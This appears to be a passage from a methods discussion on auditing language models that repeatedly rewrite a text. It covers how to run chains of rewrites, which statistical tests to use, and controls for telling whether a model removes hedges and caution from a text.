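With δ = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and τ = 1, this ratio is 0.09 for one pass, 0.28 for the average of ten separate single-pass summaries, and 0.53 for a chain of ten passes. The chain does better than averaging because the judge's error enters only once. If the judge made no errors, the two methods would be equally good. Chains are therefore most useful when scoring is unreliable or expensive, as it often is when the judge scores how certain a text sounds.

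A single long chain can drift far from its source by chance. With the same σ and no systematic tendency, a typical chain ends up about 2.5 points from its source after 25 passes. Each pass carries over the random changes from earlier ones, so the whole chain counts as one independent observation rather than 25.

An auditor should run separate chains of rewrites from many sources and compare the final texts. If 17 of 20 chains, each from a different source, end with a text that expresses more certainty than its source, the sign test gives a *p* of 0.003. If a source has several chains, the auditor should average their results before running the test.

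The source texts should start on both sides of the suspected attractor, as they did in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, so that flattening can be distinguished from a shift in one direction. Texts at the very end of a scale can give misleading results because random changes can only move them inward.

A text that is rewritten repeatedly will tend to sound more certain even if the model drops details without regard to their meaning, because words like "may" disappear and don't return. To control for this, the auditor can plant equal numbers of hedges and neutral details, such as dates and street names, and compare how long they last. Only a faster loss of hedges would suggest that the model tends to remove caution.

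A chain's endpoint doesn't reliably show how much a single pass changes a text. In the two-state example, rates ten times smaller lead to the same 20%. After the first pass, the model is working on text that a model wrote, so a change that appears only at the thirtieth pass may never affect an article written by a person. Scoring the first few passes as well as the last shows when the change begins. The auditor can then test for the suspected tendency in single-pass versions of new, human-written sources. None of these studies ran the same chains with people, so a human baseline would also require new tests.
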